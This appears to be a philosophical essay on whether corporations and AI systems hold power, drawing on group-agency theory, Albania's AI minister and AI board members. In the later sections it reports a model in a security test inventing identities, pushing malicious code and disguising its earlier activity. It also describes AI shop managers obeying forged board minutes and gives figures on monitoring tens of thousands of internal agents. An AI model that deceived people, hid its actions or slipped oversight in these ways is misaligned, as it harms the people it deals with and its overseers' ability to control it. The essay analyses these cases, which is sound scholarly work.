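If the board votes on P and Q and then applies the policy, it gives up the requirement to treat claims alike, because a majority vote settles P and Q but not closure. This procedure suits a body that has to give reasons for its decisions. It works only if the members agree about which questions come first, and they may not. A director who is certain that the town needs its depot might start from that belief and conclude that the policy, or one of the reports, must be wrong.

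### Views that no member holds

A group that votes separately on each premise of an argument can adopt a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has two supporters, so the company accepts all three claims and decides to give up the pay rise.

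This is a problem for the view that talk about a group's attitudes is always shorthand for talk about its members' attitudes. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws just means that all or most industrial workers are. List, who quotes him, thinks he may be right about the working class, which is too loosely organized to be an agent. But "the company has decided that the sacrifice is worth making" can't mean that most of the employees think so, because none of them does.

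An individualist can offer a better paraphrase. "The freight company's board accepts closure" could mean that at least three directors accept P, at least three accept Q, and the people involved treat these votes as settling the matter under the policy. This paraphrase mentions only people and the rules they follow. Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, argues that discursive dilemmas show only that an analysis in terms of members must account for the group's procedures.

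Botting seems right that the example contains nothing besides people and a procedure. But asking each director about closure would not reveal the company's view on it. If another board also had two directors in favour, but the other three all rejected P, the same procedure would keep the depot open. The company's attitudes are irreducible in the limited sense that they depend on members' opinions about several questions and need not match anybody's opinion on the question the company has to decide.

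Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, accepts that group agents exist but doubts that voting can create them, because combining votes is not reasoning. For example, Ames and Cole may both accept P for different reasons, and would then disagree about the next depot. In her view, a group agent exists to the extent that people reason together from a common point of view. Some of their thoughts then belong to the group's point of view instead of their own separate ones. A director might be thinking from the group's point of view when she argues sincerely in the boardroom for closing the depot where her brother works.

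Rovane does not offer this as a realistic model for very large groups. By her standard, five directors who talk through a closure are a better candidate for being an agent in their own right than a company with 8,000 employees. Much of what people ordinarily call corporate power would then belong to no corporate agent.

### From attitudes to power

A company can hold a view that none of its members holds without having a power that none of them holds. Suppose the freight company's board passes P and Q, and the depot closes. Cole could have saved it by voting no on P, Dunn by voting no on Q, and Ames or Brandt by voting no on either. By Abizadeh's test, all four have partial power over the closure, because the votes that passed P and Q were sufficient to close the depot, and removing any one of these directors' votes would have left the rest insufficient. This includes Cole and Dunn, who both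 oppose the closure. The directors' opinions on closure don't match the company's, but the power to close the depot still seems to belong to the directors jointly.

An argument for irreducible power must also show that the company controls outcomes in a way that its members do not, even together. List supplies part of this argument with his account of control, which requires that an agent could have chosen otherwise and that its own attitudes made the difference to what it did. The freight company can meet both requirements, but its directors may still jointly hold the power to produce its judgment, as with the majority decision in the exclusion argument.

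An organization may be able to keep a long commitment that its present members, even acting together, cannot. Suppose a bank lends a company money for thirty years because six successive boards have kept to the same published policy on closures. The present directors can follow the policy today, but they cannot make their successors follow it. The bank is relying on the company to keep forming consistent judgments as its people change. The company may be able to do so if its procedures are stable enough to constrain whoever joins the board.

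An individualist can still say that past, present and future directors hold this power jointly. But most of these people will never meet, and some are not yet born, so calling the power theirs is much less natural than it was with three directors in one room.

### Who chooses the procedure

Members choose an organization's procedures and can usually change them. If three directors dislike the results of voting on P and Q, they can vote directly on closure instead. If the chief executive knows all five directors' opinions and decides what they vote on, she can close the depot or save it as she likes. She then holds most of the power over the depot, even though the board's judgment differs from most directors' opinions.

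A defender of group agency can reply that parents and teachers help form a child's character, but they don't hold the powers that the child later exercises as an adult. This comparison works only if an organization's procedure is about as hard to change as an adult's character. Parents can't simply revise how their adult child reasons, but directors may be able to revise their own procedure at their next meeting. If the procedure is in the company's charter, and changing it takes a vote of 100,000 shareholders, the directors in practice have to keep it. So the objection is strong against a board that votes however it likes, and weaker against a court or a company whose rules are hard to amend.

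Many members cannot change an organization's goals. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* describes Kira, a composite of several real people, who helps to run the diversity office at an American state university. She believes in the office's purpose, but she spends her days answering emails and attending meetings, and often feels powerless to turn ideas into action. The article suggests that this feeling is common because members of such groups can't easily see or revise the group's goals. Kira's experience is some evidence that she has little power over the university, but it is poor evidence that the university has power of its own, because the president and trustees might be able to change the goals that she cannot.

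### A dominant chief executive

If the directors always adopt the chief executive's opinions, the company can be consistent. List and Pettit count this as a way around their theorem, since it drops the requirement to treat members alike. But it also makes the company's attitudes the same as hers, so the company has no separate attitudes for an individualist to reduce. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* excludes dictatorships from its discussion because they are borderline cases of group agents.

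More realistically, according to List and Pettit, an organization might give one person, or a few, the authority to decide only when members' judgments conflict, and let other members appeal. They think that company directors often have a role like this, and that shareholders who dislike the results can revolt. (The earlier evidence about scattered shareholders suggests that this threat is often weak.)

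Suppose the freight company's chief executive wants to close a profitable depot to punish a town that criticized her, but the company's recorded policy forbids it. If the directors refuse and she accepts this, the company has goals that differ from hers. If they make an exception whenever she wants one, the policy has no influence, and French's decision structure is just the means by which she gets her way. A company can therefore be a group agent under one chief executive and stop being one under the next, without any change to its charter.

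### Whether group minds are a useful shorthand

A sceptic can agree that treating companies as agents is useful but deny that they are agents. For example, a rival that wants to cut its own prices will ask what the freight company wants and how it expects the market to develop. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that anything counts as having beliefs and goals if people can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. The sceptic will say that this sets too low a standard for agency.

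List answers with an argument from science. Economists explain firms' behaviour by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as rational players. If the best explanations of something's behaviour require treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to think it is one, and the same kind of reason physicists have to believe in gravity.

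These explanations may not be indispensable. Someone who knew the procedure and every director's opinion on P and Q could predict the closure without considering what the company believes. But they would have to start again whenever a director left, while a bank that had studied the company's policy might not. So attributing beliefs and goals to the company is more than a convenience when the same pattern of decisions persists through changes of personnel. This is evidence that the company is an agent, but only indirect evidence that it holds power.

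### Blame that no member deserves

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout Townsend Thoresen, the company that operated the ferry. But the courts found nobody legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List, who takes the example from Pettit, calls this a responsibility gap. The gap may close if the company itself can be responsible.

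List warns that when no individual is to blame for a harm, it doesn't follow that the group is. He imagines people being hurt in a town-centre stampede caused by an unforeseeable combination of movements. Neither the pedestrians, the police nor the local government did anything wrong, and it would be silly to blame the crowd. After some disasters, there may be less blame to assign than people would like. So to be fit to be held responsible, an agent must be able to make judgments about right and wrong and act on them, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and have control over its choices. List sees no reason why a well-organized company could not meet these conditions.

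The philosopher David Copp devised cases in which a group seems to be to blame but its members do not. In one, which Botting discusses, a gunman threatens to kill a prime minister unless she releases a prisoner, which only she has the authority to do. She gives in. Copp thinks that the danger to her life excuses her but not the government. Miller answers that she is morally responsible but not blameworthy, and that the government is not morally responsible, because the other ministers did not know what was happening and could not have prevented it. Ludwig thinks that she is to blame, since her office required her to put public duty first, but that blaming her would serve no purpose.

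Botting partly agrees with Copp that a group can be fully responsible when no member is, because a member can have a private excuse that the group lacks. But he thinks the group's responsibility still depends on facts about its members' moral situation, such as the prime minister's duty not to release the prisoner, which the threat to her life outweighed. This seems sensible, and it is compatible with the reductive account of power, because a group can bear a responsibility that no member fully shares without having a power that no member has. In this case, the prime minister was the one who could release the prisoner, whoever deserves the blame.

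Inferring a company's power from its responsibility for a harm doesn't help settle the dispute. On List's conditions, a company that is responsible for a harm must have had control over it, and therefore power. But to show that the company was responsible, one would first have to show that it had control, which the individualist denies. Fining companies doesn't show that they have power of their own either, because a fine can be worthwhile just because it gives directors and shareholders a reason to be more careful.

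List proposes that regulators let companies do high-stakes work only if their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. If Townsend Thoresen did not meet that standard, he says, it should never have had permission to run a ferry service. A company too disorganized to act on safety information can do terrible damage, but it is a poor candidate for holding power in its own right, because it has little control over whether the damage happens. The managers who could have ordered proper safety checks are better candidates.

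## Whether an AI system can hold power

Suppose the freight company buys an AI system that assigns each load to a depot. Over six months the system sends less and less freight through the town's depot. The depot starts to lose money, and the directors vote to close it. Nobody at the company meant to run the depot down. The routing system seems to have had some power over the town, and an individualist can accept this while denying that companies hold power.

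### Only single agents, or only human beings

Individualism about power can mean that only single agents hold power, or that only human beings do. The difference rarely matters, because the single agents in most disputes about power are people. But the objection that a company is just many people following rules doesn't apply to the routing system, which isn't made of people. If the system counts as a single agent, someone who holds only the first view should accept that it can hold power.

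The system may not be a single agent. The same program may run as 40 copies, one for each depot, none with access to the others' records. The individualist then has to decide whether the agent is the program or each copy, a question that doesn't come up with people.

The claim that only human beings hold power needs a separate argument. Weber supplies one, since he counted behaviour as action only if the individual attaches a meaning to it. He thought that people can understand a machine only through the purposes others had in making and using it. On this view, when a weaver makes cloth on a loom, only the weaver acts.

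This works less well for the routing system. If a driver asks why his load went by the coast road, a useful answer might be that the system expected ice in the hills and was trying to avoid delays. The programmers' purposes would not explain the choice, because the programmers never considered that road. Weber himself did not strictly exclude nonhumans. He thought that many animals understand commands and anger in a way that goes beyond instinct, and that a sociology of people's relations with animals was possible in theory.

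The philosopher Manuel Velasquez makes a stricter argument against corporate agency, which Fourie (2026) describes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Velasquez holds that a person's beliefs and intentions literally reside in a conscious mind, while a company has them only in an "as if" sense, by analogy with people or because the law requires everyone to treat it that way. His argument would also exclude an AI system that isn't conscious. Other philosophers, known as enactivists, hold that only something that maintains itself, as living things do, can be an agent. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros conclude on these grounds that current language models are not agents. The routing system would fail the same test, because it doesn't depend on delivering freight on time to keep itself alive.

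These philosophers may be right about minds, but their conditions seem too strict for power. A river that floods a depot has no aims, so it makes no sense to ask what would change its mind. If the town widened its access road and the routing system then started sending freight there again, the council would have good reason to find out what else the system responds to, whether or not it is conscious. Consciousness seems to matter more to whether people can wrong the system than to whether it has power over them. Still, Gilabert's definition of power requires voluntary control, so anyone who accepts it and thinks that only conscious beings act voluntarily will conclude that the system has no power.

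### List's comparison with organizations

List argued in 2021 that AI systems can be agents for the same reason companies can. Both can have states that work as beliefs and goals, and both can act on them. In his view, agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware". He suggests that a company is a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is people following procedures.

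Whether a particular system meets the conditions is an empirical question. Dennett would count the routing system as an agent if people could usefully predict it by attributing beliefs and goals to it. List treats successful predictions as good evidence that something is an agent, but not as what makes it one. On List's view, a chatbot that talks convincingly about its goals might turn out to have none once we look more closely at how it works.

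The analogy between companies and AI systems fails because they depend on people in different ways. A company is made of people, and what they think and do determines what the company thinks and does. People usually only influence an AI system causally, by designing and deploying it. Two freight companies could have identical staff who make identical choices, and their routing systems could still send freight to different depots because training used different random numbers.

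Individualists can give the familiar reply that a company's directors jointly hold its power, but the routing system has no members to hold its power. They have to say that its power belongs to someone outside it, such as its owner. List compares a system's designers to parents, who don't perform their adult children's actions. The comparison is fair for a system that its designers no longer control, but most designers can still retrain their systems or switch them off.

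List also asks who is responsible when an AI system does harm. People share the responsibility if they knowingly operated the system, authorized its use or designed it. But even if they were all careful, the system may do something we would blame a person for. That alone doesn't make the system responsible, just as a hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it causes. To be responsible, the system would have to meet the same conditions as a company, including being able to make moral judgments and act on them. List thought the first AI systems came nowhere near meeting these conditions, but he saw no reason in principle why later ones couldn't.

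He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility. Otherwise, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they did nothing wrong. This seems sensible, but it wouldn't settle who had the power, because the law can make people pay for harm they could not have prevented, such as a bite by a dog they own.

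Being responsible is also different from mattering morally. List would give AI systems legal rights only if this served beings who matter for their own sake, such as people and perhaps other animals. A university, for example, can sign contracts because this helps it do useful work, not because it has interests of its own. List thinks rights that protect a being for its own sake require at least the potential for consciousness, which he believed neither companies nor the AI systems of 2021 had. On his view, an AI system could have great influence over people without being owed anything.

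### Laukyte's argument from corporate rights

The law already gives rights to companies, which are not human. Laukyte (2017) argues in *Artificial agents among us* that if an artificial agent meets the conditions that justify those rights, it would be inconsistent to refuse it similar rights because it isn't human.

Laukyte sets two basic conditions: the agent must be rational, and it must interact with other agents. Rationality here concerns behaviour, so it doesn't require a conscious mind. A working thermostat would fail the first condition if it was set to 25 °C in a room at 15 °C and aimed for 10 °C. An ordinary thermostat meets it, which is why Laukyte doesn't think rationality is enough for rights. Agents that interact can help or harm each other, which raises questions about what each is entitled to and responsible for. She argues that people can ascribe responsibility and personhood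 to agents that can take part in such interactions.

Some of the rights she has in mind are powers, because she follows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld in counting the ability to change a legal situation as a kind of right. If the routing system had the right to make contracts, it could hire a haulier in its own name and would owe him the fee. The law would then have given the system a power, much as it gives powers to a tax inspector.

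But companies may not be a good precedent. Directors exercise a company's rights, shareholders receive its profits, and a court can punish people who abuse its legal status. If companies are given rights partly because they have such people, a routing system lacks part of that justification. Laukyte's supporters could answer that a legislature might require the system to hold money or insurance so that the haulier gets paid. Even then, her argument would show that some AI systems ought to receive certain legal powers, not that any already has them.

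### AI as an instrument

The routing system could be an agent and still have no power over the town, if it does only what the company wants. On the instrument view, the power exercised through an AI system belongs to whoever deploys it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) accepts this view for some systems but not for others. Automatic authorities are automated systems used to exercise power over people by determining what those people can know, what they can have and what their options are. Some examples help to allocate housing, set insurance prices or decide who gets a visa.

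Lazar proposes a rough test for whether the system itself has power. If A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control, then A very likely has power over B. The table applies the test to three versions of the routing system, all of which can ruin the depot.

| Version | Could it do otherwise? | Does anyone effectively control it? |
|---|---|---|
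| It sends every load by the shortest road | No, its rule allows only one route | Yes, whoever wrote the rule |
| It learns its own routes, and a manager reviews them every Friday | Yes, its goal leaves many routes open | Yes, the manager can reverse its choices |
| It learns its own routes and changes thousands an hour, and nobody can follow its reasons | Yes | Perhaps not |

The last answer is uncertain because the company could still switch the system off. If doing so would disrupt work for only an afternoon, the company is in control. If it would stop deliveries for a month, the company is in roughly the position of Michels's party members, who depended on their leaders too much to let them resign. Those leaders knew this and threatened to resign, but the routing system may have no information about how hard it is to replace.

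Lazar's test is meant to pick out clear cases, so failing it doesn't prove that a system has no power. A depot manager works under the chief executive's control but still has power over which drivers get the night shift. An instrument theorist should explain why a routing system with similar discretion has none. One possible answer is that the manager can refuse orders. AI systems refuse requests too, but usually because their developers trained them to. When an image generator won't draw a celebrity, Lazar thinks the developer is partly using the model to govern its users. A system that successfully refused its own developer would be stronger evidence of independent power.

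Fourie describes an incident closer to this. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, while pursuing a goal it had received in a security test, invented several identities and tried to talk a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that AI systems can adopt goals nobody programmed into them. It is also some evidence against the view that an AI system is always an instrument, because hiding its activity made the system harder to control. But whether the system had power over the maintainer depends on whether the deception could have worked.

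Lazar also regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users, but this is more doubtful. A developer can't check millions of conversations as they happen, but it can change how the chatbot behaves in all of them, and users can ignore what the chatbot tells them. Perhaps the developer has the power to decide what the chatbot generally says about vaccines, and the chatbot has a little power over how it persuades a particular user.

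### Power without intentional action

The routing system affected the town by doing something, but Abizadeh argues that agents can also hold power without acting. His main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen know what he wants. When they learn that a police officer is building a case against him, they kill the officer without telling the godfather. Abizadeh calls this elicitory power. The godfather's preferences bring about the killing without any intentional action on his part.

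The result depends on what the godfather would want, so he isn't just lucky. If his aims had favoured sparing the officer, the henchmen would have done so. They don't have to fear him. In another version, he is a figurehead who can't punish anyone, and they follow his wishes because the gang needs some way to coordinate against its rivals.

Abizadeh calls elicitory power structural when an agent has it because of its position in a social structure. He thinks an agent can have structural power even when other people's preferences alone produce the outcome. Suppose a small business owner can't leave town for family reasons. The government keeps taxes low because it fears that hundreds of other owners will leave, so the owner gets the low taxes he wants. If small businesses came to need educated workers, and their owners preferred higher taxes to pay for schools, he would get higher taxes instead.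 By contrast, someone who benefits from a clean water system has no power over it, because it would go on supplying water even if she came to prefer kombucha.

The godfather is a more convincing example than the business owner, and a better one to compare with AI. If the owner alone changed his mind about taxes, nothing would happen, so Dowding would probably call him lucky.

Suppose depot managers notice that the routing system sends less freight to depots whose trucks leave late. They start sending trucks out half empty to be on time, although nobody has asked them to. If the system favoured full trucks, they would fill them. This looks like elicitory power, provided that the system has preferences. Abizadeh limits power to intentional agents, and he defines preferences as overall rankings that respond to the agent's judgment about reasons. A programmed punctuality target doesn't qualify,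 because the system can't reconsider it, so the managers are responding to the wishes of whoever set the target. A language model that changes its recommendations when someone gives it a good reason is a better candidate, if its preferences are stable enough for people to anticipate.

An account of power can therefore require something like a mind even if it doesn't require intentional action. If the henchmen coordinated by tossing a coin, the coin would not have power over them. Some theorists attribute power to social structures, which have no preferences, and in that sense an AI system could have power, as could a road network. Abizadeh sets this sense of "power" aside because he is writing about the power of agents.

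His condition also has the surprising implication that a chatbot can change the result of an election without anyone exercising power. Lazar points out that a tiny effect on each voter can decide a close election. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly split between two parties, and a chatbot's answers lead one in 200 supporters of one party to switch to the other. The other party gains 25,000 voters and wins by 50,000 votes. If the developer arranged this, it exercised power over the result. But if the slant came from the training data, and neither the developer nor the chatbot favoured it, nobody exercised power, just as nobody would have if a flood on election day had changed the winner.

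### Treated as powerful

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They think policymakers don't have to settle what goes on inside AI systems.

They argue that AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans, select what people read and make financial trades, all with little human involvement. In their view, these systems wield power themselves, whereas the printing press and electricity mostly increased the power of the people who used them. They call this claim functional rather than ontological, meaning that it rests on the part AI systems play in society and doesn't attribute consciousness or personhood to them. They say that states and enterprises count as actors for a similar reason.

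One objection is that being treated as powerful differs from having power. If villagers leave gifts for a volcano, the volcano gains no power over them, though the priest who interprets its rumblings may. Similarly, if a bank chose the score that loan applicants need and can lower it, the bank had the power when it turned an applicant down, even though she may feel that the computer decided. The tasks that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list don't settle whether an AI system holds power, because a system can carry out a task with little supervision while somebody else decides how it does so.

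The objection is weaker when power depends on acceptance. As Searle argued, a tax inspector has her powers because people recognize her as an inspector, so being treated as powerful is part of what makes her powerful. If a country accepted an AI system as a government minister, the system might therefore seem to have a minister's power.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to trying this. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella began as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would award all public tenders and keep them completely free of corruption, but the government gave no details of how humans would oversee it. Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes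 his argument that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals.

Rama has a point, since an AI system has no family to threaten. But a bidder who can't bribe the minister can still try to bribe the people who write the criteria or maintain the software.

People also remained formally in charge. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that Diella will not handle procurement alone, and that the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. If officials can reject Diella's recommendations and Rama can have it altered, it fails Lazar's test. Diella resembles the figurehead godfather, except that it isn't clear whether Diella wants anything.

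Some critics suspect Diella's title mainly protects the people behind it. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. If that accusation is true, Diella's reputation for honesty helped people who already had power.

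A lawsuit also shows whom others hold responsible. Diella has the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha, who says she agreed only to their use on the public services website. Her contract ended on 31 December 2025. According to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*, she sued the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, a private company and the state's information agency, but not Diella. Τα Νέα reported that by early March 2026 a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had allowed the case to go ahead.

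Rama was still promoting Diella a year after the appointment. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he called it an AI instrument in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, which seems more accurate than "minister".

### AI systems on company boards

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, similarly announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. VITAL was not legally a director, and the firm treated it as an observer. But the human members agreed not to make investments that VITAL didn't support, which nominally gave it a veto. By Coleman's measure, a member with a veto has complete power to prevent action. The humans could have dropped their agreement at any meeting, however, so VITAL could block an investment only while they kept it.

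In 2024, International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi gave an AI system a seat on its board as a non-voting observer. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI would have a vote on its board.

If each member has one vote, an AI member has the same formal voting power as any human member, but in practice the people who run the system may have gained an extra vote. A chairman has to persuade a human director and may fail, whereas if he controls an AI director, he can test several versions of the board papers on a copy of it before the meeting and submit one that the copy approves. The AI's vote would be harder to control if an outside body ran the system and every member saw the same papers.

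### Laws against AI officeholders and AI persons

Many legal systems would not let the freight company appoint its routing system as a director. Delaware requires every director to be a human being. English law requires at least one human director and lets companies fill the other seats, but an AI system is neither a human being nor a company. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing AI systems as legal persons. A 2025 Ohio bill also proposed barring them from serving as company directors or officers.

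As List recounts, a 2017 European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Critics said that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. In 2020 the Parliament instead stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

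Legal personhood would not have given these robots much power by itself. Fourie distinguishes it from legal agency, the ability to change rights and duties by acting. A newborn baby is a legal person and can own a depot, but she can't sell it, so her guardian has the power to decide. An AI system with the legal status of a baby would also need a guardian, probably the company that built it.

Denying AI systems personhood doesn't prevent them from gaining power either. Suppose the freight company's directors approve every depot closure the routing system recommends and can't check its figures. The five directors who vote are all human, as Delaware requires. But if it is roughly right to say that a chief executive holds the power to close depots when the directors always follow her, the same should be true of a routing system, as long as it has goals of its own and nobody else controls its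 recommendations. The directors could take that power back by refusing a recommendation, but they would first need an independent way to tell which ones to refuse.

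## Who holds power in an organization staffed by AI

Human directors who approve whatever a routing system recommends could still refuse tomorrow. The freight company could remove that possibility by replacing all its people with AI systems. Suppose it does this over ten years, starting with the clerks and drivers and ending with the board, and keeps its rules, trucks and 40 depots throughout. This is a replacement test, and the table shows who can close the depot under each account.

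| AI systems now do the work of | Reductive account | Non-reductive account |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks and drivers | Three directors, with the help of the chief executive and the depot manager | The company, acting through the same people |
| Managers as well | Three directors and the chief executive, unless the AI supplier interferes | The company, acting through its board and its software |
| The chief executive as well | Three directors, if they control what the system proposes | The company, unless the board adopts all the system's opinions |
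| The directors as well | Other people, the AI systems, or nobody | The company, if the systems still decide by its rules |

Replacing the clerks and drivers with software and self-driving trucks probably increases the directors' power. A clerk could have leaked the closure plan to the local newspaper, and 40 drivers could have stopped the closure by striking. The software and trucks are much less likely to do either.

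Replacing the managers with AI can shift power to the AI's supplier. By Barnard's standard, a closure letter has authority only if the depot manager accepts it. A human manager would refuse to lock the gates with people inside. An AI manager may refuse too, but what it refuses depends largely on how its supplier trained it. One supplier can therefore change how all 40 depots respond, a decision that 40 managers used to make separately. An individualist can count the supplier's staff among the directors' helpers, but the supplier is itself a company, which raises the same question about who holds its power.

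A human chief executive could save a depot by refusing to propose its closure. An AI chief executive can do the same only if the directors cannot rewrite its instructions. If they can, they gain the control over the agenda that the human executive had. But if they depend on the AI's figures and have stopped checking them, they lose power. In that case the non-reductive account also has a problem, because a company whose board adopts one executive's opinions has no separate opinions of its own.

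Suppose the law then allows AI directors, and the five new ones disagree about the depot's losses and its traffic exactly as Ames, Brandt, Cole, Dunn and Ellis did. If they vote on the reasons, the depot closes even though three of the five would keep it open. List and Pettit's theorem requires the voters' judgments to be complete and consistent, but it doesn't require the voters to be human. So if the procedure made the company an agent when people followed it, it should still do so when AIs follow it. But five copies of one model that read the same papers would probably share most judgments, including mistaken ones. The company would then look more like a single AI agent with five votes. The case for a group agent would be stronger if the directors were different models, or copies with access to different records.

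### What an individualist can say about an all-AI board

If no people are left on the board or the staff, an individualist has to say that the power to close the depot belongs to other people, to the AI systems, or to nobody.

The obvious candidates are the shareholders, the AI developer and the regulators. Suppose the AI directors decide to close a depot, which takes three weeks, and the next annual meeting is eleven months away. The shareholders can decide at that meeting whether to keep the AI directors, but by then it will be too late to save the depot. The developer might be able to act within a day by changing the model to give more weight to local jobs. But it has never heard of the town, and it has thousands of customers, so the change would affect many other decisions too. A regulator may be able to forbid the closure, but it could already do that when the directors were human, so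 it hasn't gained the power the human directors lost.

This answer works much better for a company with one attentive owner. If she reads every proposal and can switch the directors off before the gates close, she effectively controls them, and it is natural to treat them as her instruments.

An individualist who thinks that only single agents, human or not, hold power can say that any three AI directors jointly hold the power to close the depot, just as three people did. This requires the systems to be agents that nobody else effectively controls. Someone who thinks that only humans hold power can't say this, and may have to conclude that nobody has the power to close the depot, although it will close as soon as three systems vote to close it. This conclusion is hard to accept if the council can write to the board, point out an error in the traffic figures and get a different decision.

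A simpler, non-reductive explanation is that the company had the power to close the depot all along and still has it. This is probably one of the better arguments for a non-reductive account. But that power may just have passed from people to machines.

### Companies without human members

The all-AI company still has 100,000 human shareholders. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that an American company could do without human owners too. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of firm whose members write most of its rules in an operating agreement. His method has four steps:

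1. A woman forms an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain computer system decides.
3. She gives the company the property it needs, such as a depot and some trucks.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

If the agreement stays in force, the system can hire hauliers and sell the depot in the company's name. It controls a legal person without becoming one. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern thought an operating agreement might override this rule. He also suggested forming two LLCs that are each other's only members, so that neither is ever without a member.

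Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted much of this analysis in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that such companies would have their greatest advantage in crime and terrorism, partly because the threat of prison doesn't deter a program. He doubted that a ban would work, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can easily move to another jurisdiction. Jurisdictions that compete for registrations also have little reason to be strict. A 2021 US law required many companies to report the people who own or control them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies.

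The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that Bayern had misread the statutes. The rules on companies without members do seem intended only to let a firm continue after its last member dies, while somebody finds a successor. Delaware dissolves an LLC that loses its last member unless somebody arranges for a new one, normally within 90 days. A 2021 Wyoming law let software manage certain LLCs, but only if the software could still be updated. No court appears to have approved a company that has no human members and is controlled by a program.

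If Bayern's method did work, the individualist could no longer suggest that shareholders hold the company's power. A court could still wind up the company, but that is different from having the power to close one of its depots. The woman who wrote the operating agreement chose the system, but she gave up her control when she withdrew.

### Businesses and research that AI systems run

Experiments with AI-run businesses have mostly been small. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the fridge. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold them metal cubes for less than it had paid, so the shop lost money.

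In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a similar shop in its own newsroom. An AI managed the shop, and another AI was later added as chief executive to supervise it. A journalist showed the two systems forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's authority. After some argument the systems accepted the minutes, and everything in the shop became free.

Much better models have since appeared, so these shops' losses are a poor guide to what AI managers can do now. The forged minutes matter more, because they let the journalist, who held no office in the business, get the outcome by convincing the AI systems that the board had decided on it. Forgery works on people too, though a human manager could have phoned a director. If AI staff obey whoever appears to hold an office, some of that office's power passes to anyone who can forge a convincing document.

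AI developers have given AI a much larger role in their own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power.

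Anthropic uses "leads" to mean AL4. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the definition of AL4, at which the AI can do most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, while a human supervises. Claude did at least large parts under close human direction in more than 90% of the work, which includes the 26% it led. It was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

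According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. This is a little like asking managers to report how much of a company's work managers do. Even a rater that doesn't flatter may share the blind spots of the model it rates. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

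In places, little human supervision remains. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews completed actions and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of these, or one in 2,000.

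The 26% figure describes who does the work, but someone else may have power over it. If the freight company's chief executive tells an AI system to find savings in the north and it plans a closure from start to finish, the AI has led the task, but she can still reject the plan. However, she needs time to judge it. At Anthropic, human review has become the constraint as Claude generates more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewers who are short of time may begin to approve work they have barely read.

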